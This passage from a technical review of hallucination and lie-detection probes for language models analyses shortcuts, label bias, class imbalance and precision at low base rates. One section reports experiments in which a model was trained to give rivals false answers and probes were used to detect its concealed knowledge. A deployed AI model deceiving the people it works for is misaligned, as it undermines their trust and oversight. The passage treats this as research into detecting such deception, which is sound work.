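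That conclusion may be too strong for the linear probe. Its reported AUROC nearly always equals its reported recall, which happens when both are calculated from yes-or-no outputs and recall is averaged over the two classes. If they were calculated this way, the AUROC of 0.514 measures the probe at a single threshold. The F1 of 0.33 in the same row is about what a classifier gets by putting nearly every answer in one of two equally large classes. The probe may therefore have had the wrong threshold for SQuAD but ranked the answers better than an AUROC of 0.514 implies. A wrong threshold can't explain ReDeEP's low AUROC of 0.516 if that figure comes from continuous scores.

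### Six writers, six rates

Pooling answers from several models adds another shortcut. In RAGTruth, about 14% of the answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contain hallucinations, compared with 66% of those by Mistral 7B. A probe that recognised each model's style could use that difference to predict the labels.

The counts that Niu and colleagues published for each model and task can be used to calculate how well the two shortcuts together predict the labels. Suppose a detector scores each answer by how often the model that wrote it hallucinates on that task, so that all of Mistral's summaries get the same score. This detector would have an AUROC of 0.84 over the whole corpus without checking any claims.

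*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 on answers by all six models and compares it with ReDeEP's 0.73 to 0.75. But the ReDeEP scores are for Llama 2 7B alone, where a detector can't gain by recognizing which model wrote an answer. The new detector may well be better, but this comparison can't show that. The scores of 0.88 to 0.89 in *Grounding Probes* also come from answers by the six models and need to be checked for the same problem.

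### When two targets agree on every example

RAGTruth contains counterexamples to its shortcut, since some data-to-text answers are true and many summaries are hallucinated. A researcher can give these examples more weight in training, but this is impossible when the training data contain no counterexamples. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing, where two candidate targets have the same label on every training example.

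Jayabahu studied shortcuts in training labels with a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. In ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe on those trials alone to detect the true bit produces the same probe as training it to detect the prescribed answer. Adding more ally trials would not show which of the two the probe detects.

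The descriptions differ only on rival trials, where the two labels are opposites. Whenever the probe ranks two rival trials correctly by the true bit, it ranks them incorrectly by the prescribed answer. Its two scores therefore always satisfy

AUROC(true bit) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it answered every rival falsely. At the last layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, which means they ranked the trials almost perfectly in reverse, much as probes trained without negated statements can do. This low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth, because a new linear probe, trained on ally and rival trials together, scored 1.000 on the same hidden states.

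The mixed training set had 700 trials against roughly 350, so part of the improvement could come from the extra examples. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe might detect a stored copy of the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. There the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 of an instructed Gemma model and reached 1.000 only in later layers, a delay that simple copying wouldn't explain.

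Probes that have learned different targets can all score perfectly on the familiar kind of trial. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of system prompts and compared two probes on each, one trained on that prompt and one trained on a reference prompt and reused unchanged. On one prompt, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the rival trials the probe trained on that prompt scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986.

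Separating two targets requires test cases where they disagree, in both directions where possible. Lu compared correctness with a model's own judgement, and the cases that separate these are wrong answers that the model accepts and right answers that it rejects. For truth and task in RAGTruth, they are true data-to-text answers and hallucinated answers to the other tasks. If the training data also includes such cases, the label no longer fits both targets, though it may still fit another that nobody has considered.

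### What lie detectors learn from their training data

Comparing lie detectors is a direct way to test how much the training data matter. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, all linear, that differ mainly in their training data. The test questions, such as whether the Earth goes round the Sun once a year, have undisputed answers. Three language models answered each question twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer.

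In this setup, the system prompt gives the label away, because every false answer follows a prompt that sets up a character. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the true and the false answer both follow the character's prompt. They also built tests in which truth goes against another concept. In the compliance test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B, with 1 meaning that true answers always rank above false ones:

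| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, with negations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

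The first two probes were trained on examples in which a system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. Their scores fell below 0.5 once the prompt no longer predicted the label. The next two were trained without a prompt that predicted the label, and their scores barely dropped. But all four ranked answers mostly by whether they followed the instruction, because true answers in their training data usually followed it too.

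The last row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues propose. They added yes-no questions to its training data, with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so the true answer was disobedient and very improbable. They also added statements about chemical elements, but the instructions are the most likely reason for the rise from 0.105 to 1.000. A linear probe could evidently represent the right boundary even before these additions.

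The perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since the training data were designed to break the link between compliance and truth. The improvement from 0.885 to 0.976 when true and false answers share a prompt is more informative, although compliance and truth are opposed there too. Other shortcuts probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the tests for individual concepts, but only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a prompt.

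Von Klinski and colleagues study lying, which is a different target from hallucination. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, and they left out questions that the assistant got wrong, so their data contain no honest mistakes. The same method can still be used for hallucination, by finding a concept that accompanies the label and then building cases where one occurs without the other.

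### Labels that depend on length

The labels can introduce a shortcut. Many researchers have labeled a model's own answers using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, then combines the shares of the answer and the reference that this sequence covers. Answers that score below 0.3 usually count as hallucinated.

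Suppose the reference answer is "Paris". An answer of n words that contains "Paris" once has a precision of 1/n and a recall of 1, so its score is

ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1)

When the reference answer is "Paris", the six-word answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination, while "Lyon, not Paris" has three words, scores 0.5 and counts as correct. With a one-word reference, no answer of six or more words can pass, even if it repeats the name. A probe trained on these labels would learn to detect long answers.

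Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had three people check 200 answers by Mistral 7B. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong were wrong according to the annotators, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini marked as wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on a random sample.

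They then scored six detectors with both kinds of label. For Mistral on questions from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 with overlap labels to 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini's labels. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, but it divides by the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, however, the AUROC of perplexity rose from 0.733 with overlap labels to 0.789 with GPT-4o-mini's.

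Answer length explains much of the difference. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of sampled answers vary, and its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with answer length for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers up to four times raised an AUROC based on overlap labels from 0.852 to 0.964, even though repetition adds no information.

Answer length is still informative with better labels. In *The Illusion of Progress*, with GPT-4o-mini's labels and a few example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for EigenScore and 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers may be longer, or GPT-4o-mini may judge long answers more strictly. None of the paper's detectors learned from labels. A trained probe could pick up a length bias in the labels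 more directly, because its weights would be fitted to them.

Human labels contain errors too. Niu and colleagues had two people label each RAGTruth answer, and the two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination, but both could have missed the same error. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round of annotation for 408 answers to questions and summaries, which increased the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. The paper's own re-check of the whole test set found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels contain. This re-check mainly covered answers where an automatic checker disagreed with the original label, so errors that the checker shared with the annotators could remain.

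These omissions may have strengthened the task shortcut. Finding more hallucinations can raise the rates for questions and summaries a good deal but the data-to-text rate only slightly, because over four fifths of the data-to-text answers in the Llama 2 7B test set already count as hallucinated. This would narrow the gap between tasks.

Errors that annotators miss also make it harder to test an automatic judge against human labels. *TPA* (2025) compared Claude Opus 4.6's labels with the human ones on 450 RAGTruth answers and found 82% agreement. The annotators were presumably wrong in some of the other 18%, so the judge may be more than 82% accurate.

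### Controls for each shortcut

The easiest control to run is again a classifier that doesn't use the hidden states, given the task, the writer and the length of the answer as well as the question's wording. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, models answered 62%, 33% and 20% of the questions correctly in three categories, so the category alone predicted correctness fairly well. A probe on the hidden states beat the best classifier of this kind at predicting correctness by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. At predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, the probe led by 7.4 points.

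If the data combine several tasks or writers, researchers should also report a score for each group, using only pairs of answers from the same group. This removes the comparisons that the data-to-text rule gets right from the task alone. *RAGScope* (2026) does this for RAGTruth's tasks. Its detector did better than word overlap with the source on questions but worse on data-to-text, a difference that the pooled score does not show. The pooled score is still useful for reviewing answers from all the tasks in one queue.

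Length needs a similar control. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched hallucinated and true answers by length, and length alone then scored between 0.50 and 0.53. Another option is to test the detector separately within bands of similar length. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, the number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, higher than any of the study's 46 uncertainty measures. Within five length bands, it averaged only 0.54 to 0.57. Length may have been predictive partly because it differs by task, since data-to-text answers are the longest and the rule based on task alone scored 0.81 for the same model.

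The detector in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) passed this test, scoring between 0.955 and 0.980 in each of four length bands. It scored lower on the longest tenth of the answers (0.865), but there were only 31 of them.

A control for length can also remove real information. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems gave an AUROC of 0.807. This fell to 0.474 after removing what length could predict, so the word count was only a measure of length. But harder problems take longer to solve and produce more errors, so length was a legitimate warning sign in that setting. It was unreliable on multiple-choice questions, where scores ranged from 0.521 to 0.798.

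*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty by using hidden states from early in the model's reasoning to compare two answers to the same question. Across questions, the hidden states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

If two targets agree on every training example, only new examples can separate them, and the suspected shortcut determines which ones to collect. For example, a probe that may have learned obedience needs true answers that break an instruction. Jayabahu also recommends reporting results from one unchanged probe alongside results from probes retrained for each condition, because retraining can create differences that look like changes in the model. If the labels are automatic, people should check a sample that includes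 long correct answers and short wrong ones, where a bias towards length would show up first.

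## Class imbalance and the rate of hallucination in use

A probe that avoids every known shortcut can still be of little use, because most of its warnings may be false alarms. The share of false alarms depends partly on how often the language model hallucinates in actual use. In paired datasets, about half the answers are hallucinated by design, but a good model answering everyday questions may get only one in twenty or one in a hundred wrong.

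The term "class imbalance" can refer to three separate problems:

- The training data may contain many more true answers than hallucinated ones.
- The base rate in use may differ from the share of hallucinations in the training data.
- Some errors may be rare within the hallucinated class, such as contradictions of a source in a dataset that consists mostly of wrong dates.

Changing one number in the probe can correct for a new base rate, but not for a shortage of examples of hallucinations in general or of one kind of error.

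### What a new base rate changes in a linear probe

Let π be the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an answer with hidden state h is hallucinated are

ln [P(hallucinated | h) / P(true | h)] = ln [p(h | hallucinated) / p(h | true)] + ln [π / (1 − π)]

The first term on the right compares how common this hidden state is among hallucinated answers and among true ones. Only the second term contains the base rate. In a logistic regression, the left side is the total w·h + b. Suppose the base rate changes to π′ while the hidden states within each class stay the same. The weights w then stay the same, and only the constant changes:

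b′ = b + ln [π′ / (1 − π′)] − ln [π / (1 − π)]

This adjustment is called prior correction. With balanced training data the last term is zero, and for a base rate of 5% the middle term is ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94. For a hidden state with a total of 0.4, the balanced probe gives a 60% probability of hallucination, which the correction lowers to σ(−2.54), or about 7%. An answer is more likely to be hallucinated than true only if the balanced probe gives it a probability above 95%.

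Since the correction lowers every total by the same amount, it doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC. Someone who only wants the most suspicious answers at the top of a list can skip it. It matters when the probe has a fixed threshold or when people read its output as a probability. The correction also works for an MLP probe if its probabilities were accurate at the old base rate.

Class weights shift the constant b in the opposite direction. Counting every hallucinated example c times during training adds ln c to b. If 5% of the examples are hallucinated, c = 19 balances the classes and raises b by 2.94. In the ideal case, balancing the classes and then correcting for the true base rate gives back the original probe.

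The ideal case requires plenty of examples and log-odds that really are linear in h. If they are only roughly linear, the best weights depend on which examples count most, so balancing changes w as well. One experiment suggests that the change can be small. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, studied models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. They trained an MLP on the model's attention patterns, its output scores and simple features of the caption, once with the natural classes and once with balanced ones:

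| Training data | Accuracy, natural test set | AUROC, natural test set | Accuracy, balanced test set | AUROC, balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 89.8% | 0.922 | 72.5% | 0.876 |
| Balanced | 87.2% | 0.923 | 77.6% | 0.877 |

Balancing the training data changed accuracy by 3 to 5 points, up on the balanced test set and down on the unbalanced one, but changed AUROC by only 0.001. A shift in the classifier's constant term would produce this pattern. AUROC differed between the two test sets because Zohrabi and colleagues balanced the classes at each caption position, so position no longer helped predict the label.

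### Too few hallucinated examples

The smaller class largely determines how precisely a probe can learn. Suppose a training set has 1,000 answers, 50 of them hallucinated, and each number in the hidden state has variance v within each class. The variance of an estimated mean shift is then

v × (1/50 + 1/950) ≈ 0.021v

A balanced set of 190 answers, 95 in each class, would give an estimate just as precise as these 1,000 do. Even with unlimited true answers, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 100 answers in each class. Class weights don't help, since they make the same 50 hallucinated answers count more without adding information.

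With few hallucinated examples, an irrelevant feature can also look meaningful more easily. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that is present in half of all cases regardless of the label. The chance that it has the same value in all n examples of the smaller class is 2^(1−n). For ten hallucinated answers this is 1 in 512, so among 4,096 such features about eight would be constant across all ten. With twenty answers, the expected number falls below 0.01. The true answers reduce the risk, because about half of them will have the same value and show that the feature isn't decisive. But a probe can combine several such features, and the numbers in a hidden state aren't binary, so the risk falls more slowly than the formula suggests.

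Hackstein and Bender tested this on images. In one experiment, an irrelevant feature accompanied 90% of the smaller class and 10% of the larger one, and the smaller class had 100 examples. Adding examples of the larger class at first improved average accuracy across the four combinations of class and feature, but it fell again when the larger class was thirty times the size of the smaller. They also trained a classifier on slightly altered images that had changed its verdict, each with a correct label. In one test on faces, this gave an F1 of 89.6%, compared with 77.6% for balanced training batches. But the labels came from a second classifier trained on much better data, so the method had information that the baseline lacked. For a hallucination probe, the equivalent would be to change one detail in an answer and have a person check the result.

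Labelling errors also do more harm when hallucinations are rare. Suppose an automatic judge marks every real hallucination correctly but also marks 2% of true answers as hallucinated. In a balanced set of 1,000 answers, the "hallucinated" class would contain 10 wrong labels and 500 right ones. At a base rate of 5%, it would contain 19 wrong labels and 50 right ones, so more than a quarter of the class would be true answers. A class weight of 19 would then multiply the influence of the wrong labels along with the right ones.

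### Groups and kinds of error with different rates

A single correction also fails when the rate of hallucination differs between groups of answers, as it does between the tasks in RAGTruth. Suppose a balanced probe gives a 70% probability of hallucination to two answers, one from a group with a base rate of 5% and the other from a group with a base rate of 40%. Correcting each for its own group's base rate gives 11% and 61%. These corrections can also change the ranking of answers and the AUROC. For example, if the probe gave another answer from the low-rate group a probability of 90%, the correction would reduce it to 32%, moving it from above the answer from the high-rate group to below it.

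The overall base rate can also rise because the mix of groups has changed. If users start asking more hard questions, for example, both classes will contain a larger share of hidden states from hard questions. This violates prior correction's assumption that the distribution of hidden states within each class stays the same.

The mix of hallucinations can also differ between the dataset and actual use. Suppose 90% of the hallucinations in a dataset are wrong dates and 10% are contradictions of a source, and a probe catches 85% of the wrong dates and 30% of the contradictions. It catches just under 80% overall. If the two kinds are equally common in use, it catches only 57.5%, even if the overall rate of hallucination is the same. Balancing true and hallucinated answers doesn't correct this. Checkervarty's experiments suggest that the problem can be serious, since training a probe on one kind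 of failure often did little to help it detect another. It is therefore worth measuring the catch rate for each kind of error separately and weighting the average by the proportions expected in use.

### How precision falls with the base rate

Let r be the share of hallucinations that a detector catches and a the share of true answers that it wrongly flags. Its precision is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

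Suppose it catches 80% of hallucinations and flags 10% of true answers. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93, which would be a good result in most of the research on probes. For 10,000 answers, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Hallucinations caught | True answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
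| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but at a base rate of 1%, a reviewer would have to check more than thirteen flagged answers, on average, to find one hallucination.

The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds of a hallucination, π/(1 − π), multiplied by r/a. In this example, r/a is 8. At a base rate of 1%, r/a would have to be 99 for half the flags to be correct, so a detector that catches 80% of hallucinations could flag only 0.8% of true answers.

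Raising the threshold is one way to increase r/a. With the same bell curves, flagging 1% of true answers instead of 10% raises precision at a base rate of 1% from 7% to about 30%, but reduces the share of hallucinations caught from 80% to about 42%. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a hallucination is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag every answer with more than a 10% probability of being a hallucination. These probabilities have to be correct for the base rate in use.

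Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, give a practical example. They tested tools that check whether entries in a bibliography are genuine, an urgent problem for scientific conferences now that language models invent references. The tools don't use hidden states, but the arithmetic is the same. About 54% of the entries in the main test set contain fabricated or wrong details, whereas Kim and colleagues consider 2% realistic for a conference. The precision figures below follow from their measured rates:

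| Tool | Fakes caught | Valid entries flagged | Precision at 54% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the article's identifier | 22% | 4% | 86% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 87% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 3% |

Kim and colleagues point out that the base rate barely affects how the tools rank by precision, because r/a determines the order. Precision depends on how many fakes a tool catches as well as on its false-alarm rate, which they describe as the bottleneck. In the table, looking up the identifier produces the fewest false alarms but has lower precision than Gemini because it catches so few fakes.

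The ranking by F1 changes with the base rate. On the test set, Sonnet's F1 is 0.89 and Gemini's is 0.63. At a base rate of 2%, the same catch rates and false-alarm rates give F1 scores of 0.19 for Sonnet and 0.24 for Gemini. A team that picks a detector by its F1 on balanced data may therefore pick the wrong one.

The best system in the study runs a database checker, then passes uncertain entries to a language model. With Sonnet as the second stage, it caught 99% of the fakes and flagged 3.7% of valid entries. If 2% of entries were fake, its precision would be only about 35%. Kim and colleagues treat its results as an upper limit because they developed the checker alongside the benchmark.

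Even 2% may be too high. An audit found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, or 1.1%. A paper usually has dozens of references, so the share of references that are fabricated could be much lower than 2%, unless the audit missed most of them. The benchmark also counts references to real papers with wrong details, which are presumably more common than fabricated ones.

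### Measuring the rates that precision depends on

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked the formula in finance, where they could find out which detections were real. Their detector looks for economic announcements by scanning share-index prices for sudden moves. They ran it on three sets of dates and compared the results with official calendars:

| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
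|---|---|---|
| Meetings of the US central bank | 100% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 18% |

The formula predicts a precision of 17.7% on the third set, close to the measured 18.3%, whereas averaging the precision on the first two sets would give about 95%. Huang and colleagues used the catch rate measured on the third set itself, so this was not a pure forecast. By their counts, the catch rate was about 90% on the central bank's dates and 66% on the third set. Even a catch rate of 90% would have given a precision of only about 23% on the third set, so most of the fall in precision came from the base rate.

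The central bank's dates contain no negative cases, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. Small tests of probes have a milder version of this problem. A balanced test set of 80 answers contains 40 true ones. Even if the probe flags none of them, its real false-alarm rate could be as high as 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. At a base rate of 1%, a probe that catches 80% of hallucinations would have a precision of 10% if its false-alarm rate were 7%, and 89% if it were 0.1%. The test can't distinguish between these two cases. Estimating precision at low base rates therefore takes thousands of true answers, which are easier to collect than hallucinations.

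The false-alarm rate can also change in use. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of the valid entries in the main HALLMARK test, but 76% of those for papers from 2024 and 2025. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in most of the language models, and attribute it to papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. Precision calculated with the 41% rate would be too high for these recent papers.

The base rate itself is hard to measure when hallucinations are rare. The direct method is to label a random sample of answers from actual use, and at a base rate of 1% a sample of 500 contains about five hallucinations. Another method starts from the share q of all answers that the detector flags. Since q = πr + (1 − π)a, the base rate is

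π = (q − a) / (r − a)

If the detector with r = 0.8 and a = 0.1 flags 13.5% of answers, the estimated base rate is 0.035/0.7, or 5%. This estimate requires no new labels but is very sensitive to errors in a. If the actual false-alarm rate is 12% instead of 10%, the same 13.5% implies a base rate of only 2.2%.

### Predictions that follow the training data

Detectors in use often flag about the same share of text as was hallucinated in their training data. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven detectors on 6,461 answers from six tasks, including summaries, translations and biographies. People had marked the exact words in these answers that were wrong or unsupported. All seven detectors read text rather than hidden states, so the results apply to probes only by analogy.

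The share of hallucinated words varies widely between datasets. It is 3% in RAGTruth's summaries and 47% in a set of short summaries that mostly come from older, weaker models. A version of Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth marked few words in every set of summaries. This suited RAGTruth's own test set, where the model's average F1 was 0.835, but it marked too few words in the summaries from older models and scored 0.357. A small model trained on PsiloQA, a set of questions in which 96% of the training answers contain a hallucination, marked far too many words where errors were rare, and scored 0.072 on RAGTruth's questions.

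These F1 scores exaggerate the contrast because a detector can also score well by matching the base rate. Huang and Lane appear to calculate F1 for each answer and then average, with a score of 1 when an answer has no errors and the detector flags nothing. A detector that never flagged anything would then get a score equal to the share of error-free answers. The older summaries average about 20 words, so most are probably a single sentence. Since 91% of them contain an error, flagging every sentence would score about 0.91, which is about the same as the highest sentence-level score on this set, the PsiloQA detector's 0.906.

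The base rate in training can't be the whole explanation. Another detector, LettuceDetect, was trained on the same RAGTruth data as the Llama model, yet Huang and Lane describe it as marking too much on the older summaries. It scored 0.559 there, compared with 0.357 for the Llama model. The datasets also differ in subject, and their annotators followed different rules about how many words to mark. A prompted GPT-5-mini, which had no training set of this kind, performed more evenly across tasks. With reasoning on, its F1 for marking words ranged from 0.40 to 0.60, while the RAGTruth detector's ranged from 0.35 to 0.87.

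Huang and Lane conclude that balancing the classes is not enough, and that training data should include rare kinds of error and reflect the rate of hallucination expected in use. They didn't test this by training a detector on balanced data, but their description of PsiloQA supports it. The share of hallucinated words in its answers is spread fairly evenly from low to high, yet almost no answers are free of errors. Balancing hallucinated and correct words would therefore still leave few error-free answers for training a detector.

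### Resampling and balancing within groups

Resampling is the main alternative to class weights. Removing true answers until the classes are equal is quick but wastes data. In the example with 50 hallucinated and 950 true answers, it leaves 50 of each and nearly doubles the variance of the estimated mean shift, from 0.021v to 0.04v. Repeating the hallucinated answers to equalise the classes keeps all the data and has the same effect as a class weight of 19. It also increases the total training loss, which weakens regularisation unless the researcher adjusts C. After either kind of resampling, the probe's probabilities need prior correction.

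Of these options, only adding new hallucinations provides more information. But if another model writes them on request, the enlarged class may be easy to recognise by its style.

HaloProbe balances the classes within groups because hallucination rates differ between groups. In image descriptions, objects that aren't in the image tend to appear late in the caption, and the model seldom mentions them twice. A detector could therefore do quite well using only a word's position and how often it is repeated. A detector that labeled every object correct would be right 84% of the time.

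These differences can also reverse a comparison. On average over whole captions, the model pays more attention to the image when it names a real object than when it invents one. At most positions, however, attention is at least as high for invented objects. The overall average reverses because attention falls as the caption gets longer and invented objects tend to come later, an example of Simpson's paradox. Someone who looked only at the overall average would conclude that low attention is a sign of hallucination.

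Zohrabi and colleagues therefore train two classifiers. The first learns from data in which real and invented objects are equally common at each position and number of repetitions, so those features no longer predict the label. The second uses the natural data and estimates the rate of hallucination from those features alone. If f is the first classifier's probability of a hallucination and g the second's, the combined probability is

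p = fg / [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

This is prior correction with a separate base rate for each group. It still uses position and repetition as evidence, but the first classifier can't use them in place of the internal signals.

Zohrabi and colleagues tested whether HaloProbe relies less on the shortcut by selecting invented objects from early in the captions and real objects from late in them. A classifier trained in the usual way got 52.7% right, little better than guessing, while HaloProbe got 62.3%. HaloProbe therefore does better where the shortcut is misleading, but it is still wrong about more than a third of these objects.

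On ordinary captions, using two classifiers instead of one makes a clearer difference when the detector is used to correct captions than it does in AUROC. GPT-5 deleted the objects that HaloProbe flagged in captions by LLaVA-1.5, an open model, and 17.6% of the captions still contained an invented object. With a single classifier trained on the natural data using the same features, 28.8% did.

The drawbacks are that someone has to know the relevant groups in advance, and that some groups contain few hallucinations. Repeating those few hallucinations balances the numbers but makes it easier for the classifier to memorise the repeated examples. The second classifier also has to be retrained if the rates in the groups change, though the first can stay the same if the internal signals within each class and group don't change.

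### Learning from unlabelled answers

A deployed model keeps producing unlabeled answers, with hallucinations at their natural rate. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) uses such answers to train a probe, treating them as a mixture in which a share π is hallucinated and the rest are true.

HaloScope first subtracts the average hidden state from every answer's hidden state. It then finds the k directions along which the answers vary most, using a standard method called singular value decomposition. Each answer gets a score

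ζ = (1/k) Σ σⱼ (h·vⱼ)²

where vⱼ is one of these directions and σⱼ measures how much the answers vary along it. The method provisionally labels answers with a high score as hallucinated and the others as true, then trains an MLP on these labels.

The method relies on hallucinated answers being a minority and so lying further from the average, which makes it depend on the base rate. Suppose a fraction π of answers are hallucinated, and the main direction of variation runs exactly from the average true answer to the average hallucinated one, a distance D away. The overall average is then πD from the true answers and (1 − π)D from the hallucinated ones. With π = 0.1, the squared distances are 0.01D² and 0.81D², so hallucinated answers stand out. With π = 0.5, the distances are equal and the score can't separate the groups. With π = 0.7, the true answers are further from the average, and the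 method would label them as hallucinated.

Truth accounts for only a small part of the variation in hidden states, so in practice the main directions also reflect the subject of the question, the length of the answer and many other features. The method could therefore fail at a low base rate too, by labelling answers about unusual subjects as hallucinations.

For Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.810 for the same kind of classifier trained on correct labels. Du and colleagues present this as evidence that the method needs no human annotation. But they used 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. As the amount of unlabelled data varied from 100 to 512 answers, the AUROC rose and fell between 0.73 and 0.79, so a gap of 0.024 is within the range of chance variation. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary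 probe trained on the 100 labelled answers.

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, use a few labelled answers and many unlabelled ones to train a single vector, called a Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV). They add it to the hidden state of every token at one layer, which also changes the hidden states at later layers. Training adjusts the vector so that true and hallucinated answers form two compact clusters at the last layer. The detector compares a new answer with the centres of these clusters. Like LoRA, TSV changes the hidden states that the classifier reads, but it has about 4,000 trainable numbers instead of millions.

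Training begins with 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for other datasets. The method then gives the unlabelled answers provisional labels, using a technique called optimal transport, which forces the share of hallucinated labels to match the share in the labelled set. With two classes, the solution has a simple form. If p is the current probability that an answer is hallucinated and q its provisional label, then

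q / (1 − q) = β × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/ε)

With ε = 0.05, the exponent is 20, which pushes nearly every label close to 0 or 1. The method chooses a single β for all answers so that the average of q equals the required share. Like prior correction, β adds a constant to the log-odds. If the required share is wrong, the cut-off between the two labels is in the wrong place.

The method then adds the 128 most confident answers to the labelled ones and continues training. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the AUROC on the four question sets by 0.03 to 0.05, to between 0.76 and 0.86. Using correct labels for all the answers raised it by another 0.01 to 0.03. As the method used more provisional labels on TriviaQA, their accuracy fell from 100% to 87%, and the AUROC rose from 0.783 to 0.840 before falling to 0.810.

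Having few labelled examples would be a bigger problem if hallucinations were rare. If 30% of answers are hallucinated, 32 examples give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of 8 percentage points. If only 5% are, 32 examples contain one or two hallucinations on average, and there is a 19% chance that they contain none. TSV would then have no example of a hallucination to start from. Like HaloScope, TSV also needed a validation set of 100 question-answer pairs, so it takes more than 32 labelled examples in total.

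### Training without any labelled errors

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study the extreme case of imbalance, in which the detector never gets an example marked as false. They assume a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it. One of these sets, K, describes the real world, but the detector isn't told which. It receives the true statements one at a time, in any order, and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It must decide whether the model ever produces a statement outside K. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, its verdict is right and never changes again.

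Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify K from true statements alone. Research on language learning since the 1960s has shown that such identification is impossible for most collections of sets.

No detector that receives only true statements can settle on the right verdict in every case. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the language model produces all of them. Either all of them are true, or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The detector receives a list of the true statements, which may include repeats. If every statement so far is among the first hundred, the model may be hallucinating, or the later true statements may not have come up yet. If only the first n are true, the list eventually contains nothing but repeats, and the detector has to settle on "hallucinates" at some point. Now suppose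 the list repeats old statements until the detector gives that verdict, then adds the next statement, and continues like this without end. All the statements are then true, but the detector keeps returning to the wrong verdict and never settles on the right one.

The paper is wrong that detection is impossible in its example, where each set contains all the multiples of some number. The smallest number in the set of multiples of 6 is 6, which must eventually appear in the list. A detector can therefore identify the set by tracking the smallest number it has received. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

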